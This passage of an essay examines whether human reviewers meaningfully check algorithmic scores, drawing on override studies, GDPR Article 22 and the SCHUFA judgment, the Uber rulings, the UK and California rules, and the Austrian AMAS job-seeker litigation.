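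In Allegheny County, by contrast, human discretion reduced unequal treatment. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues, who compared the hotline workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm would have produced a gap of 20 per cent between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and the workers reduced it to 9 per cent. Allowing overrides can therefore increase unequal treatment in one place and reduce it in another.

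An operator may override a score without thinking that the prediction is wrong. Stevenson and Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores for people convicted of felonies. They found that higher scores led to longer sentences, but that judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that his age is a reason for a shorter sentence. The judges also used the scores less over time. Green and Chen report similar results for bail decisions in Kentucky and Virginia, where judges often overrode recommendations to release people and the tools produced no significant, lasting rise in releases.

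### Why the findings conflict

The disagreement may come partly from differences in the tasks studied. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that much of the research on automation bias took place in aircraft cockpits and other settings where the operator has to diagnose a present condition, such as an engine fire, which a pilot can in principle check. Research on undue distrust has mostly used predictions, such as sales or exam results, which can't be checked yet and which even the best model will often get wrong. Profiling scores are mostly predictions too, which may be why judges have come to rely on them less over time. But the hotline tool also makes predictions, and its users kept using it without always following it.

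Having information that the model lacks probably matters more. The admissions officers and hotline workers had such information, unlike the online participants. It also seems to matter at Georgia State University, where advisers use an algorithm to help decide which students to contact. Schechtman and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Lee and colleagues, estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm did not have. But extra information doesn't guarantee good overrides, as the Kentucky judges show.

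The studies' settings differ in too many ways to settle the matter. The admissions officers were experienced and had long files, while the online workers were laypeople reading short profiles. Lee and colleagues varied the score but not the workplace, and they say they cannot tell which feature of the workplace weakened the score's influence. The existing studies offer only loose guidance about a loan clerk who sees a short file and a red field, and whose manager expects him to respect it.

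### What an override share can show

Organisations that use scores can easily count how often their staff depart from them, but they can't safely infer rubber-stamping from a rate near zero or independent judgment from a higher one.

Suppose a bank decides 1,000 loan applications and the score is wrong in 100 of them. The clerks override it 50 times, so the override share is 5 per cent. Every decision is yes or no, so an override corrects an error if the score was wrong and creates one if it was right.

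| | Wrong scores overridden | Wrong scores left in place | Right scores overridden | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 well-aimed overrides | 45 | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| 50 badly aimed overrides | 5 | 95 | 45 | 140 |

With the same 5 per cent override rate, the clerks either remove a net 40 errors or add 40. The overrides that add errors are no worse than chance, because one score in ten is wrong and 50 applications chosen at random would include about five wrong scores. To reduce errors, the clerks must be right in more than half of their overrides, or at least 26 of the 50.

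A low share of decisions that depart from the score is just as ambiguous, because people may be following the score or reaching the same decisions on their own. In the admissions experiment, the proportion of applicants admitted rose steadily with the score on the screen. But the models had learned from earlier decisions at the same university, so the officers would often have agreed with the scores even without seeing them.

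Override counts miss some of the discretion that staff use. Lee and colleagues cite fieldwork by Brayne and Christin at a police department and a criminal court, which found that where staff adopted scoring tools, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the organisation. The clerk, for example, might tell the joiner to apply for an overdraft that needs no score, and the bank would record no override.

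Interpreting an override share requires separate evidence about which scores were wrong. Allegheny County had some because of the fault in its tool. Its workers declined 34 per cent of all flags but 43 per cent of the mistaken ones, so their overrides were better than random. "Mistaken" here means that the tool would not have shown the flag if it had worked properly, so the comparison leaves out cases where the tool worked properly but was wrong about a child.

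### Time and paperwork

An operator may disagree with a score and follow it anyway. Suppose the bank requires a written reason only when a clerk lends to someone in the red band, and writing it takes ten minutes on top of the fifteen he has for each applicant. Five overrides in a day would take up the time allotted to more than three other applicants. A clerk who has read the joiner's file and believes she will repay might still sign the refusal because he is behind schedule. This isn't automation bias, since he has checked the score and rejected it, but the file would look the same as if he had trusted the score.

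De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely too much on decision aids. They also cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they expect to be held accountable for their decisions. Asking operators for reasons can therefore make them more careful. But if they have to give reasons only when they override the score, they also have a motive not to override it.

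Hotline workers declined a third of the flagged reports even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval, so such a hurdle need not stop people. One possible explanation is that agreeing also had a drawback there. The county investigated as many reports as its resources allowed, about 45 per cent both before and after the tool arrived, so each investigation took time that another family might have needed. At the bank, by contrast, agreeing with a red field ends the case. No study has compared the two arrangements directly.

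Even finding out whether such pressures exist can be hard. A Dutch city uses a program called Avola to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules to an applicant's data, so its output is a legal conclusion rather than a profiling score, but as with a score, the caseworker sees a computed result and makes the final decision. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied what the city's public register of algorithms reveals about the program. They kept the city anonymous and worked with eight people, none of them caseworkers: four municipal employees, two people from an ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations.

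According to the register, caseworkers have the final say. A legal adviser from one of the civil society organisations objected that the register could not show the conditions in which they decide. The adviser suspected that caseworkers might have little time to disagree with Avola and might have to write a report for quality-assurance staff whenever they did. The researchers did not observe caseworkers at work, but they constructed a hypothetical scenario in which a caseworker trusts Avola because it "implements the law", overlooks out-of-date data and wrongly denies someone benefits.

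Municipal staff let de Troya and colleagues read the city's own assessment of the program's effects on fundamental rights. To a question about which error measures it used to evaluate Avola, the city answered that errors happen, but that "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city could therefore count every case in which a caseworker departed from Avola and still not know whether caseworkers were correcting errors or adding them.

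## When the law treats a score as the decision

EU data protection law gives people extra protection when a computer makes a serious decision about them without a human. The joiner doesn't have that protection against the bank if the clerk really decided on her loan, but she may have it if he only signed off on the result in the red field. Since December 2023, she may also have it against the bureau that produced the score.

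Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way.

### What Article 22 requires

The article applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated and its effect is serious enough. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but Recital 71, a passage in the preamble that helps courts interpret the article, says a decision may include a "measure". Its examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention, so refusing credit is clearly serious enough. If a bank used the joiner's profile only to choose which leaflet to send her, the effect would hardly be that serious.

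Article 22 describes a right, but the joiner would not have to claim it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads the article as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody objects. Hildebrandt notes that many other jurisdictions have similar default prohibitions.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU has said these include the same three rights. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

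Human involvement can therefore help or hurt the joiner, depending on when it happens. If software refuses her loan under the contract exception, she can insist that someone at the bank hear about her wrist and reconsider. If a clerk refuses the loan, and his part in the decision was real, Article 22 gives her none of those rights. That is reasonable if the clerk used his judgment, because she has already had the human review that the safeguard would give her. If he didn't, she loses the right to that review without having had one.

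### Why a signature seemed to be enough

The word "solely" seems to exclude any case where a person makes the final decision. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that processing is automated when it takes place "without human intervention". A trade guide, Mondaq's *Profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, distinguishes decisions a human makes based on profiling from decisions an algorithm makes alone, and applies the prohibition only to the second kind. The joiner's refusal would be the first kind. Noguera (2024) reports in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that companies generally believed a final human step kept them outside Article 22, even when the decision relied heavily on a score.

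The Article 29 Working Party warned in its 2017 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, for example by having staff routinely apply profiles without any real influence on the result. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, reviewed European case law and also concluded that "solely automated" processing can sometimes include human involvement. Both focused on how much the human at the end had done, whereas the CJEU later looked at the score itself.

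### The SCHUFA judgment

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Lawyers usually call the case the SCHUFA judgment, after a private German company that sells credit scores. Like the bureau's 14 per cent, these scores are based on the assumption that a person will behave as similar people did.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, which *To Score Is to Decide* (Genicot, 2023) gives as 85.96 per cent. If that figure was a probability of repayment, OQ's prospects were almost the same as the joiner's. SCHUFA also described its methods in broad terms, but would not reveal the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It said that it only supplied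 information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. OQ then sued the state in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, and SCHUFA intervened. The lender took no part in the proceedings, although the dispute also concerned it.

The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. In this kind of reference, the CJEU interprets EU law and the national court establishes the facts. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

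The CJEU found that SCHUFA's score met all three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will meet her payments. The score was solely automated because SCHUFA's software produced it by profiling. It also affected OQ significantly, because banks refused almost everyone whose score was too low. Genicot finds it curious that the court treated the banks' reliance on the score as a matter of its effects, since whether a score determines a person's fate seems to belong under "decision". Under either condition, the result depends on what lenders do with the score.

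The CJEU looked at the moment when SCHUFA calculated the score, so it didn't have to assess what the human at the bank did. Noguera writes that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse OQ. The judgment doesn't mention an employee, so a bank can't learn from it how much work by an employee would be enough.

The CJEU also argued that there would be a gap in protection if the law accepted SCHUFA's claim that it made no decisions and treated the score as mere preparation. SCHUFA would escape the restrictions of Article 22, although its score had largely settled the matter. OQ would also have no right to get from SCHUFA the information about the score's logic that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender might owe her that information if its own refusal was an automated decision, but it generally wouldn't have it, so she might not get it from either company.

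The CJEU therefore held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a third party draws on strongly. It did not decide whether the lender's refusal can also be an automated decision. If it can, Article 22 could apply to both the bureau and the bank over the joiner's loan.

Under the judgment, a bureau may still produce credit scores, but if its customers rely on them strongly, it needs one of the three exceptions. In the Wiesbaden case, the only possible basis for an exception was a provision of German law on scoring. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this provision was sufficient, because it regulates the use of a score and not its production. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but added that if the provision was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would automatically be in breach of the prohibition. The CJEU also held that national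 law may not authorise profiling that disregards the GDPR's general principles.

### How strong is "strongly"?

The CJEU sets no threshold for when a score counts as the decision. It requires the lender to draw "strongly" on the score, but also requires the score to play a "determining role", which sounds more demanding. A clerk could give the score more weight than any other factor and still lend to a third of the people in the red band. The clerk would then be drawing strongly on the score without it determining much.

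The refusal rate looks like an obvious measure, but it can mislead. Take two invented banks, and suppose it were possible to know what their clerks would have done without a score:

| Out of 100 applicants with a red field | Bank C | Bank D |
|---|---|---|
| Refused with the score on the screen | 95 | 70 |
| Would have been refused without it | 90 | 20 |
| Refused because of the score | 5 | 50 |

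Bank C refuses almost everyone in the red band, mostly because their accounts are poor and any clerk would have refused them without the score. The score changes ten times as many outcomes at bank D, where nearly a third of the people in the band still get their loans. A court that looked only at refusal rates would wrongly conclude that the score matters more at bank C. The Wiesbaden finding about what an insufficient score "leads to" is a causal claim, which ordinary lending records can't establish. Establishing it would take something like the admissions experiment, in which the score the officers saw was chosen at random.

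The child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania would have been a hard case under this test. Its workers investigated 66 per cent of the reports that the screen flagged, far fewer than "almost all", but the tool clearly changed what they did.

Courts will more easily establish that the bank relied on the score when the bank has put that reliance in writing. Genicot says that many lenders automatically refuse anyone whose score is below a threshold, even if they also use other information about applicants above it. If the joiner's bank has such a rule in its lending manual, nobody needs statistics to show that the score determined her refusal.

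### What the bureau can know about its customers

Under the judgment, whether the bureau has made a decision depends on how someone else later uses its score. Genicot points out that the same score could be a decision if one bank uses it as its only criterion, but not if another treats it as one factor among several. The GDPR requires an organisation to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point the bureau may not know how the bank receiving the score will use it. Genicot credits Binns and Veale with identifying this difficulty. It gets worse when employers or insurance companies use the same score, as they often do.

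A bureau still has some control over how its scores are used. It chooses its customers, and its contracts could require them to report how often they lend to people in each score band and forbid them to refuse anyone on the score alone. But such a ban can be a mere formality, like the clerk's signature, and a bureau that never asked for the lending figures would have an excuse for not knowing what its customers did.

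Genicot suggests a simpler solution: treating every credit agency score as a decision. The agency would then know its duties in advance. He compares his proposal with the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered them, however anyone later uses the scores. The drawback is that the law would call a score a decision even where a clerk gave it little weight, and the agency would need an exception for every score it produced. A duty to disclose, like the American one, could apply to all scores without classing them as decisions.

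### Decisions before the last one

Before the SCHUFA judgment, Binns and Veale listed five difficulties in applying Article 22 to decisions made in several stages. One is where to locate the decision, a question the court later answered for credit agencies. Another is that an organisation can automate decisions for some people while its staff give most cases proper attention. Suppose software at a bank refuses the 150 lowest-scoring applicants out of 1,000 and clerks carefully examine the other 850. The bank can truthfully say that a person reviews 85 per cent of applications, even though no person reviews the 150 that the software refuses.

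An early stage can also settle a case before any human sees it. If an employer's software picks 20 out of 400 candidates and a manager interviews all 20 at length, the manager makes the final choice. But the software made the only decision about the other 380, who never reached her. Asking whether the manager's involvement was meaningful would miss those 380 rejections.

The CJEU's broad reading of "decision" should help those 380 candidates, and online recruitment without human intervention is one of the recital's examples. The argument about a gap in protection helps them less because it concerned a company that passed its score to another company. An employer that runs its own software can't say that somebody else holds the information. Austrian courts have dealt with a score that a public employment service itself produced for job-seekers.

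The law is less clear when the early stage only makes a bad result more likely. Binns and Veale ask whether a "significant" effect means one that a system could have or one that it actually had on the person concerned. A couple whom the Home Office's marriage tool rated red might wait seventy days and then marry. The rating could have contributed to a refusal, but it caused only interviews and a delay. If only actual effects count, nobody can say at the time of the rating whether Article 22 applies, because that depends on how the investigation ends. If possible effects count, the article would cover a great many routine checks, including some that harm nobody.

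### When human involvement counts

For the bank, unlike the bureau, the clerk's part in the decision still matters. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, the person who oversees a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. Similarly, under the UK regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the country's latest data protection reform, reviewers should weigh the recommendation and take additional factors into account, such as a broken wrist.

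Uber drivers tested the idea in the Netherlands after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees in its risk team had reviewed the cases first, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what they were qualified to judge. The appeal court's approach sensibly puts the burden on the company, which can produce its instructions, training records and case notes if it has them. A driver who has lost access to the app can't find out what happened in the company's risk department.

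A much larger Uber case concerns decisions made with no human involvement. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in cooperation with CNIL, its French counterpart. The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated accounts temporarily over suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently over low customer ratings. The effect was significant because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money on the platform.

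The fine is almost 2 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), and Uber has appealed. The case shows how expensive a breach of Article 22 can be, but it is a poor guide to the joiner's case, because her bank has a clerk and the question is whether his fifteen minutes made any difference.

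The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since defined a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act sets no threshold for profiling, but ministers can make regulations that specify when involvement counts as meaningful. CJEU judgments from 2023 don't bind UK courts, so a British bureau could still argue that it only supplies information.

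The Act also makes full automation easier to justify. Mills & Reeve explain that British organisations can now rely on their legitimate interests to make fully automated decisions, which is not possible in the EU. But they must tell people about the automated decision and offer a way to contest it, including human review. A bank that can lawfully automate its refusals has less reason to employ a clerk only for his signature, since he would save it only the cost of these safeguards.

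California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

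These requirements are concrete enough that a business can check its training and instructions against them. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, including a score that a reviewer uses as the primary factor, but the final rules dropped this. In California, a score can therefore be the main reason for a refusal and still fall outside the rules if a competent person with authority analysed it. In the EU, the same reliance might make the score itself a decision.

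### The clerk under these tests

The clerk does quite well on some of the requirements, because he talked to the joiner, had her account history in front of him and formed his own opinion. But he sees only the words "high risk", so it is hard to say that he knows how to interpret the score. California exempts much of the personal data used in consumer lending because federal law already covers it, but if its test applied here, the bank would probably fail for this reason alone. Giving the clerk a page of training on what "high risk" means might be enough for the bank to pass.

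Whether he had authority depends on the bank. The table below applies EU law to four ways the bank might use the red field. The percentages are invented, and the last two columns are estimates of how a court might rule.

| What the bank does with a red field | Loans granted in the red band | Has the bureau made a decision? | Is the clerk's refusal solely automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids clerks to lend | 0% | Yes | Very probably, since he can't change the result |
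| Lets clerks lend if they write a reason | 3% | Probably | Open to dispute |
| Tells clerks to weigh it with everything else | 40% | Probably not | Probably not |
| Sends the file to a senior colleague for a longer interview | 40% | Unclear | Probably not, if the colleague is free to lend |

In the second row, the bank could cite the 3 per cent as proof that its clerks have real authority. The joiner could reply that a clerk who must find another ten minutes to write a reason has little authority in practice. The arrangement is consistent with both arguments, so a court would have to look at workloads and at what happens to clerks who lend too often.

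The joiner's refusal is a stronger case against the bank than its general practice. Everything the clerk learned about her favored the loan, yet he refused it because of the score. His review was real, since he listened and reached a view, but it didn't affect the result. The UK test is how far profiling produced the decision, so this would count heavily against the bank. However, deferring to a score that is usually right can also be good judgment, and no one could tell from the file whether he deferred for that reason or simply gave up.

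The tests also rely on different evidence. The SCHUFA judgment depends on what lenders generally do with low scores, whereas the Amsterdam court examined how Uber had treated particular drivers. A bank could therefore do well on the first test but badly on the second. If its clerks usually weigh the score properly but one of them refuses the joiner after fifteen seconds, the bureau has probably not made a decision in the legal sense, and the joiner's best argument is about the clerk's handling of the application.

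### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also have relaxed the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

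Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that a company could then justify automation simply because its business model depends on it. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. Her objection is serious, since companies choose their own business models. But under the strict reading, which limits the exception to decisions that only a computer can make, the exception would hardly ever apply, because people could make almost any lending decision given enough time and staff.

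The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have moved back towards the existing article. *Datenschutz-Reform* reported that their first draft removed the Commission's change, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A second draft in April restored part of the change. It kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions but put the looser reading of "necessary" into a recital, according to the explanatory note, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). A revised draft from May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept it there. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles, as the CJEU did in the SCHUFA case, so a bank could cite this one.

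On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its negotiating position on the whole package. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the two can start only after that. Until they adopt a common text, Article 22 applies as it stands.

The looser reading would mainly help banks that want to remove the clerk. The joiner's bank could more easily use the contract exception to let software refuse her, and she could then demand a human review. The reading would not settle how much a clerk has to do before his refusal no longer counts as solely automated.

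## The Austrian job-seeker score and the four rulings on it

A five-year dispute in Austria over a score for job-seekers was also about how much a human has to do. The Public Employment Service wanted its counsellors to use a program called the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS) from 1 January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned it. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023) overturned that judgment three years later, and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban again in September 2025.

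AMAS is a harder case than one where a clerk only signs under a red field, because the employment service told its counsellors to talk to each job-seeker and correct the score if they disagreed with it. The system never went into full mandatory use, so the authority and the courts had to judge how counsellors would behave largely from the service's plans.

### How AMAS sorted job-seekers

The company Synthesis built the model, and the service began testing it in November 2018. In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020), Allhutter and colleagues used the company's papers, government documents and the service's answers to official inquiries to piece together how the model worked. They didn't interview counsellors, because it was still unclear how the service would use the score.

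The model used a person's age group, gender, citizenship group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupational group and previous career, along with the state of the regional labour market and how long the service had been handling the case. It did not use information about motivation, addiction, debts or housing.

Each characteristic had a weight. The program added up a person's weights to get a total, *s*, and turned it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). It made separate predictions for the short and the long term, and these determined the group:

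| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A (high chances) | At least a 66% chance of 90 days' unsubsidised work within 7 months | Quick placement, little training |
| B (medium chances) | Everyone else | The most support, including expensive training |
| C (low chances) | At most a 25% chance of 180 days' unsubsidised work within 24 months | Less support, with supervision by an outside institution |

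The service chose to spend most on group B because, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for the other two groups. People under 25 would keep full support whatever their group. It is less clear how much group C stood to lose. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade site that reported on the 2025 ruling in detail, people in group C could still use 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures and were excluded only from expensive specialised training. That exclusion could matter more than all the remaining measures to someone who wanted to retrain.

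Gender was the most controversial variable. In an example model that Synthesis published, being female had a weight of −0.14, and care duties counted only for women. A man whose weights add up to 0.75 would have a 68 per cent chance in the short term and be in group A. A woman who differs from him only in gender would have a total of 0.61, or 65 per cent, and be in group B, where she would get more help. Near the lower cut-off, the same weight would harm women. If the long-term model also used −0.14, a man with a total of −1 would have a 27 per cent chance and stay in group B, while a woman with the same record would have 24 per cent and fall into group C. The service replied to accusations of discrimination that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. That may be true of the prediction, but it doesn't justify giving people less support because employers discriminate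 against them.

Synthesis first explained the cut-offs as the values that best separated those who found work from those who didn't. The service later told the equal treatment ombud that it had chosen them so that errors would be concentrated in group B, where a mistake was less likely to deprive someone of support. The two explanations can't both be complete. In the second, the service at least acknowledged that somebody had weighed one kind of error against another.

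The company reported that 81 to 91 per cent of the people its models placed in group C belonged there, so 9 to 19 out of every 100 people in that group would have found lasting work by the model's own definition. The company gave no such figure for group B, and Allhutter and colleagues point out that the published figures don't show how many people the models wrongly left out of groups A and C.

### What a counsellor could do about the group

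A hypothetical 52-year-old warehouse worker left a technical college one exam short of her diploma. AMAS recorded education on a three-point scale (compulsory schooling, apprenticeship or high school diploma), so her years at college don't count. The model gives her a 24 per cent long-term chance of employment and suggests group C. She wants an expensive course that would qualify her as a technician.

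According to PPC Land, the program gave counsellors information that explained a person's grouping, and each regional office had an AMAS representative who could check a result that looked implausible. The service also trained counsellors to look for things the model missed, including details of a person's qualifications. After interviewing the worker, her counsellor could move her to group B, and AMAS could not overwrite the correction when it recalculated people's groups, which it did several times a year.

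The service's guidelines also told counsellors to discuss the worker's chances with her. If she still disagreed with their assessment, they had to record that in her support agreement. The service's head said counsellors would tell job-seekers which factors had most influenced the grouping. If counsellors overruled the grouping, they were also supposed to explain why.

On paper, the counsellor is therefore much better placed than the loan clerk, but the timing of the score is a weak point. Synthesis called the score a "second opinion" and warned against letting it become the first, yet under the guidelines it was a starting point for the conversation. A counsellor who begins with "group C" may look for evidence to confirm it, and participants in Green and Chen's trials did best when they gave their own estimate before seeing the score.

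### The ban and the first judgment

On 16 August 2020, the data protection authority banned the processing from January 2021 unless the employment service had a suitable legal basis by then. Its main objection was that the law on the employment service described the service's tasks only in general terms. The authority argued that profiling created new information about people, so a statute had to provide for it expressly.

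The authority also considered AMAS an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It accepted that the internal guidelines gave counsellors the final decision, but said that they did not bind the service and that nobody could review compliance with them. In individual cases, a counsellor might rely on the score alone. It later added that counselling sessions had become shorter, which made counsellors more likely to accept the result routinely.

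On 18 December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. It found a sufficient legal basis in the existing law and saw no new information in the score, since anyone who assesses a person's chances has to weigh the same facts. It held that Article 22 prohibits only decisions made without any human intervention. It considered the guidelines binding within the service, and under them the counsellor made the final decision.

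The court said it had to decide only whether the processing was lawful, not whether the service prevented misuse, so it didn't accept or reject the authority's prediction about short sessions. Separating the two questions oversimplified the case. If counsellors accept every result, there is no longer a human decision for the score to support, and the processing is no longer what the guidelines describe.

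### What the Supreme Administrative Court decided

The authority appealed. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks after it, on 21 December 2023. It agreed with the Federal Administrative Court that the law on the employment service was clear enough to serve as a general legal basis for assessing people's chances from their data, including health data. The authority therefore lost its main objection to AMAS.

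The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had no doubt that AMAS was profiling. It held that calculating the probability is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the result decisively determines which group a person is placed in and so has a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. The counsellor's power to make the final decision does not prevent this, since the lender also had that power in the SCHUFA case, and the separation between score and decision may be purely formal.

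The employment service both produced the score and used it, so the gap in protection that the CJEU wanted to close did not exist in Austria. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the CJEU's test anyway, without discussing the difference. If other courts do the same, an employer or bank cannot avoid the test by producing its scores in-house.

The judgment then deals with the finding that training and instructions ensured that counsellors would not accept results unquestioningly. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, this finding may justify assuming that the grouping does not rest *solely* on AMAS, but it doesn't rule out that AMAS is *decisive*. A counsellor could question the warehouse worker's score, discuss it with her for twenty minutes and still put her in group C mainly because the program did.

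The Verwaltungsgerichtshof said it couldn't tell whether AMAS was in fact decisive or whether it breached Article 22, because the lower court had made no specific findings about which other factors counsellors considered, how much weight those factors carried, and what procedure the service had laid down for using the result. It set aside the 2020 judgment and told the Federal Administrative Court to hold a hearing at which both sides could add facts.

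It also said that if AMAS turned out to be decisive, the processing would be prohibited unless an exception applied. The law on the employment service evidently contained no provision that would create one. Some other legal rule might, but the Federal Administrative Court had not examined that question. The general legal basis would not have made the processing lawful in that case, since permission to process data is separate from permission to automate a decision.

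The seriousness of the grouping's effect is also unsettled. Austrian law gives job-seekers no claim to a particular support plan, so the warehouse worker would not lose a right if the service refused her course. She might still argue that losing two years' training affects her as significantly as losing a right would.

### The 2025 ruling

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the service. According to PPC Land, it found that counsellors' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". They always interviewed the job-seeker before making their assessment, and were allowed, or even obliged, to depart from the calculated value.

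The court relied on the training, the explanations of the grouping, the plausibility checks and the protection of corrections. It also relied on the service's tracking of counsellors' changes, meant to let it intervene if someone routinely accepted the results, and on the ombudsmen in each office who dealt with complaints about assessments. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations, but the court answered that there were "no indications that the consultants would nevertheless use AMAS as a decisive factor".

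Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. Eurofound reports no such attempt. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, based on a news agency report, describes the annulment of the ban as final.

### Can the design show what counsellors would do?

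The four rulings drew on much of the same evidence about counsellors. The authority thought the guidelines were too weak to prevent misuse. In 2020 the Federal Administrative Court thought they settled the matter, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that they did not establish the crucial fact. The 2025 ruling mostly added a fuller description of how the service had arranged things.

That description answers part of what the Verwaltungsgerichtshof had asked by identifying other factors that counsellors were meant to consider and the procedure they had to follow. It can't show how much those factors would have counted. The interview doesn't settle this either, because it came before the counsellor's assessment but not necessarily before the counsellor saw the score. A counsellor with full authority to change a job-seeker's group could also still be guided by the score if they believed the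 program was usually right.

There were reasons to doubt that counsellors would use their freedom much. Allhutter and colleagues describe a conflict between the instructions and the project's aims. The responsible ministry expected AMAS to save staff and money, while counsellors were supposed to explain the grouping, discuss it and justify any change, which would take time in sessions that were already short. The study also cites research by Niklas and colleagues on a similar Polish system, where counsellors rarely changed the suggested group and became suspicious of job-seekers who asked how the system had reached it. Rare changes are ambiguous evidence, but they show that counsellors can have the power to change a group and seldom use it.

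The best reply on the court's behalf is that the authority had banned the system before its full introduction. Nobody can observe how counsellors use a mandatory system until they have to use it. If the possibility of misuse were enough for a ban, no organisation could introduce a score as an aid to its staff, because that possibility always exists. The expert reports described a general tendency, and studies of real workplaces have found that operators with information of their own, as AMAS counsellors would have had, often don't follow the score. If the counsellors had started to accept every result, the monitoring was meant to reveal it.

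This is a strong argument for letting the service start, but a weaker one for the finding that the score would not be decisive. The system had never gone into full use, so the lack of any indications of a problem is not surprising. The monitoring could have produced evidence later, and the company's own figures would have helped in interpreting it. If 9 to 19 out of 100 people in group C don't belong there, a counsellor who has never moved anyone out of it has probably missed some.

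The service could have used the pilot to gather better evidence by asking some counsellors to choose a group before they saw the score, then recording how often they changed their minds. Something like the first step seems to have happened, since the Austrian Ombudsman Board reported that counsellors' assessments were on the whole more negative than the software's. The service's supporters used this to argue that the software was less prejudiced. It would have been more useful to know whether counsellors changed their assessments after seeing the score. PPC Land's account of the 2025 ruling includes no figures from the pilot, and voluntary use might have been a poor guide to what counsellors would do once AMAS was compulsory.

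It is probably too late to find out. Johannes Kopf, the head of the service, told the press after the ruling that the ban had also covered storing the data, so in autumn 2020 the service had to delete everything it had developed for AMAS. He valued the lost work at around €2.5 million. PPC Land writes that the voluntary pilot continued while the courts considered the case, which is hard to reconcile with his account. Kopf also said the service would not revive AMAS, because too much time had passed and it would now probably use AI instead of the old regression models.

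## Who is responsible for a wrong decision

The Austrian courts had to decide whether a counsellor or a program determined a job-seeker's group, but not who would be to blame if the warehouse worker lost her course through a mistake. Some philosophers think that nobody could be to blame in cases like hers. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harmful outcome for which no person or body meets the usual conditions for being held responsible.

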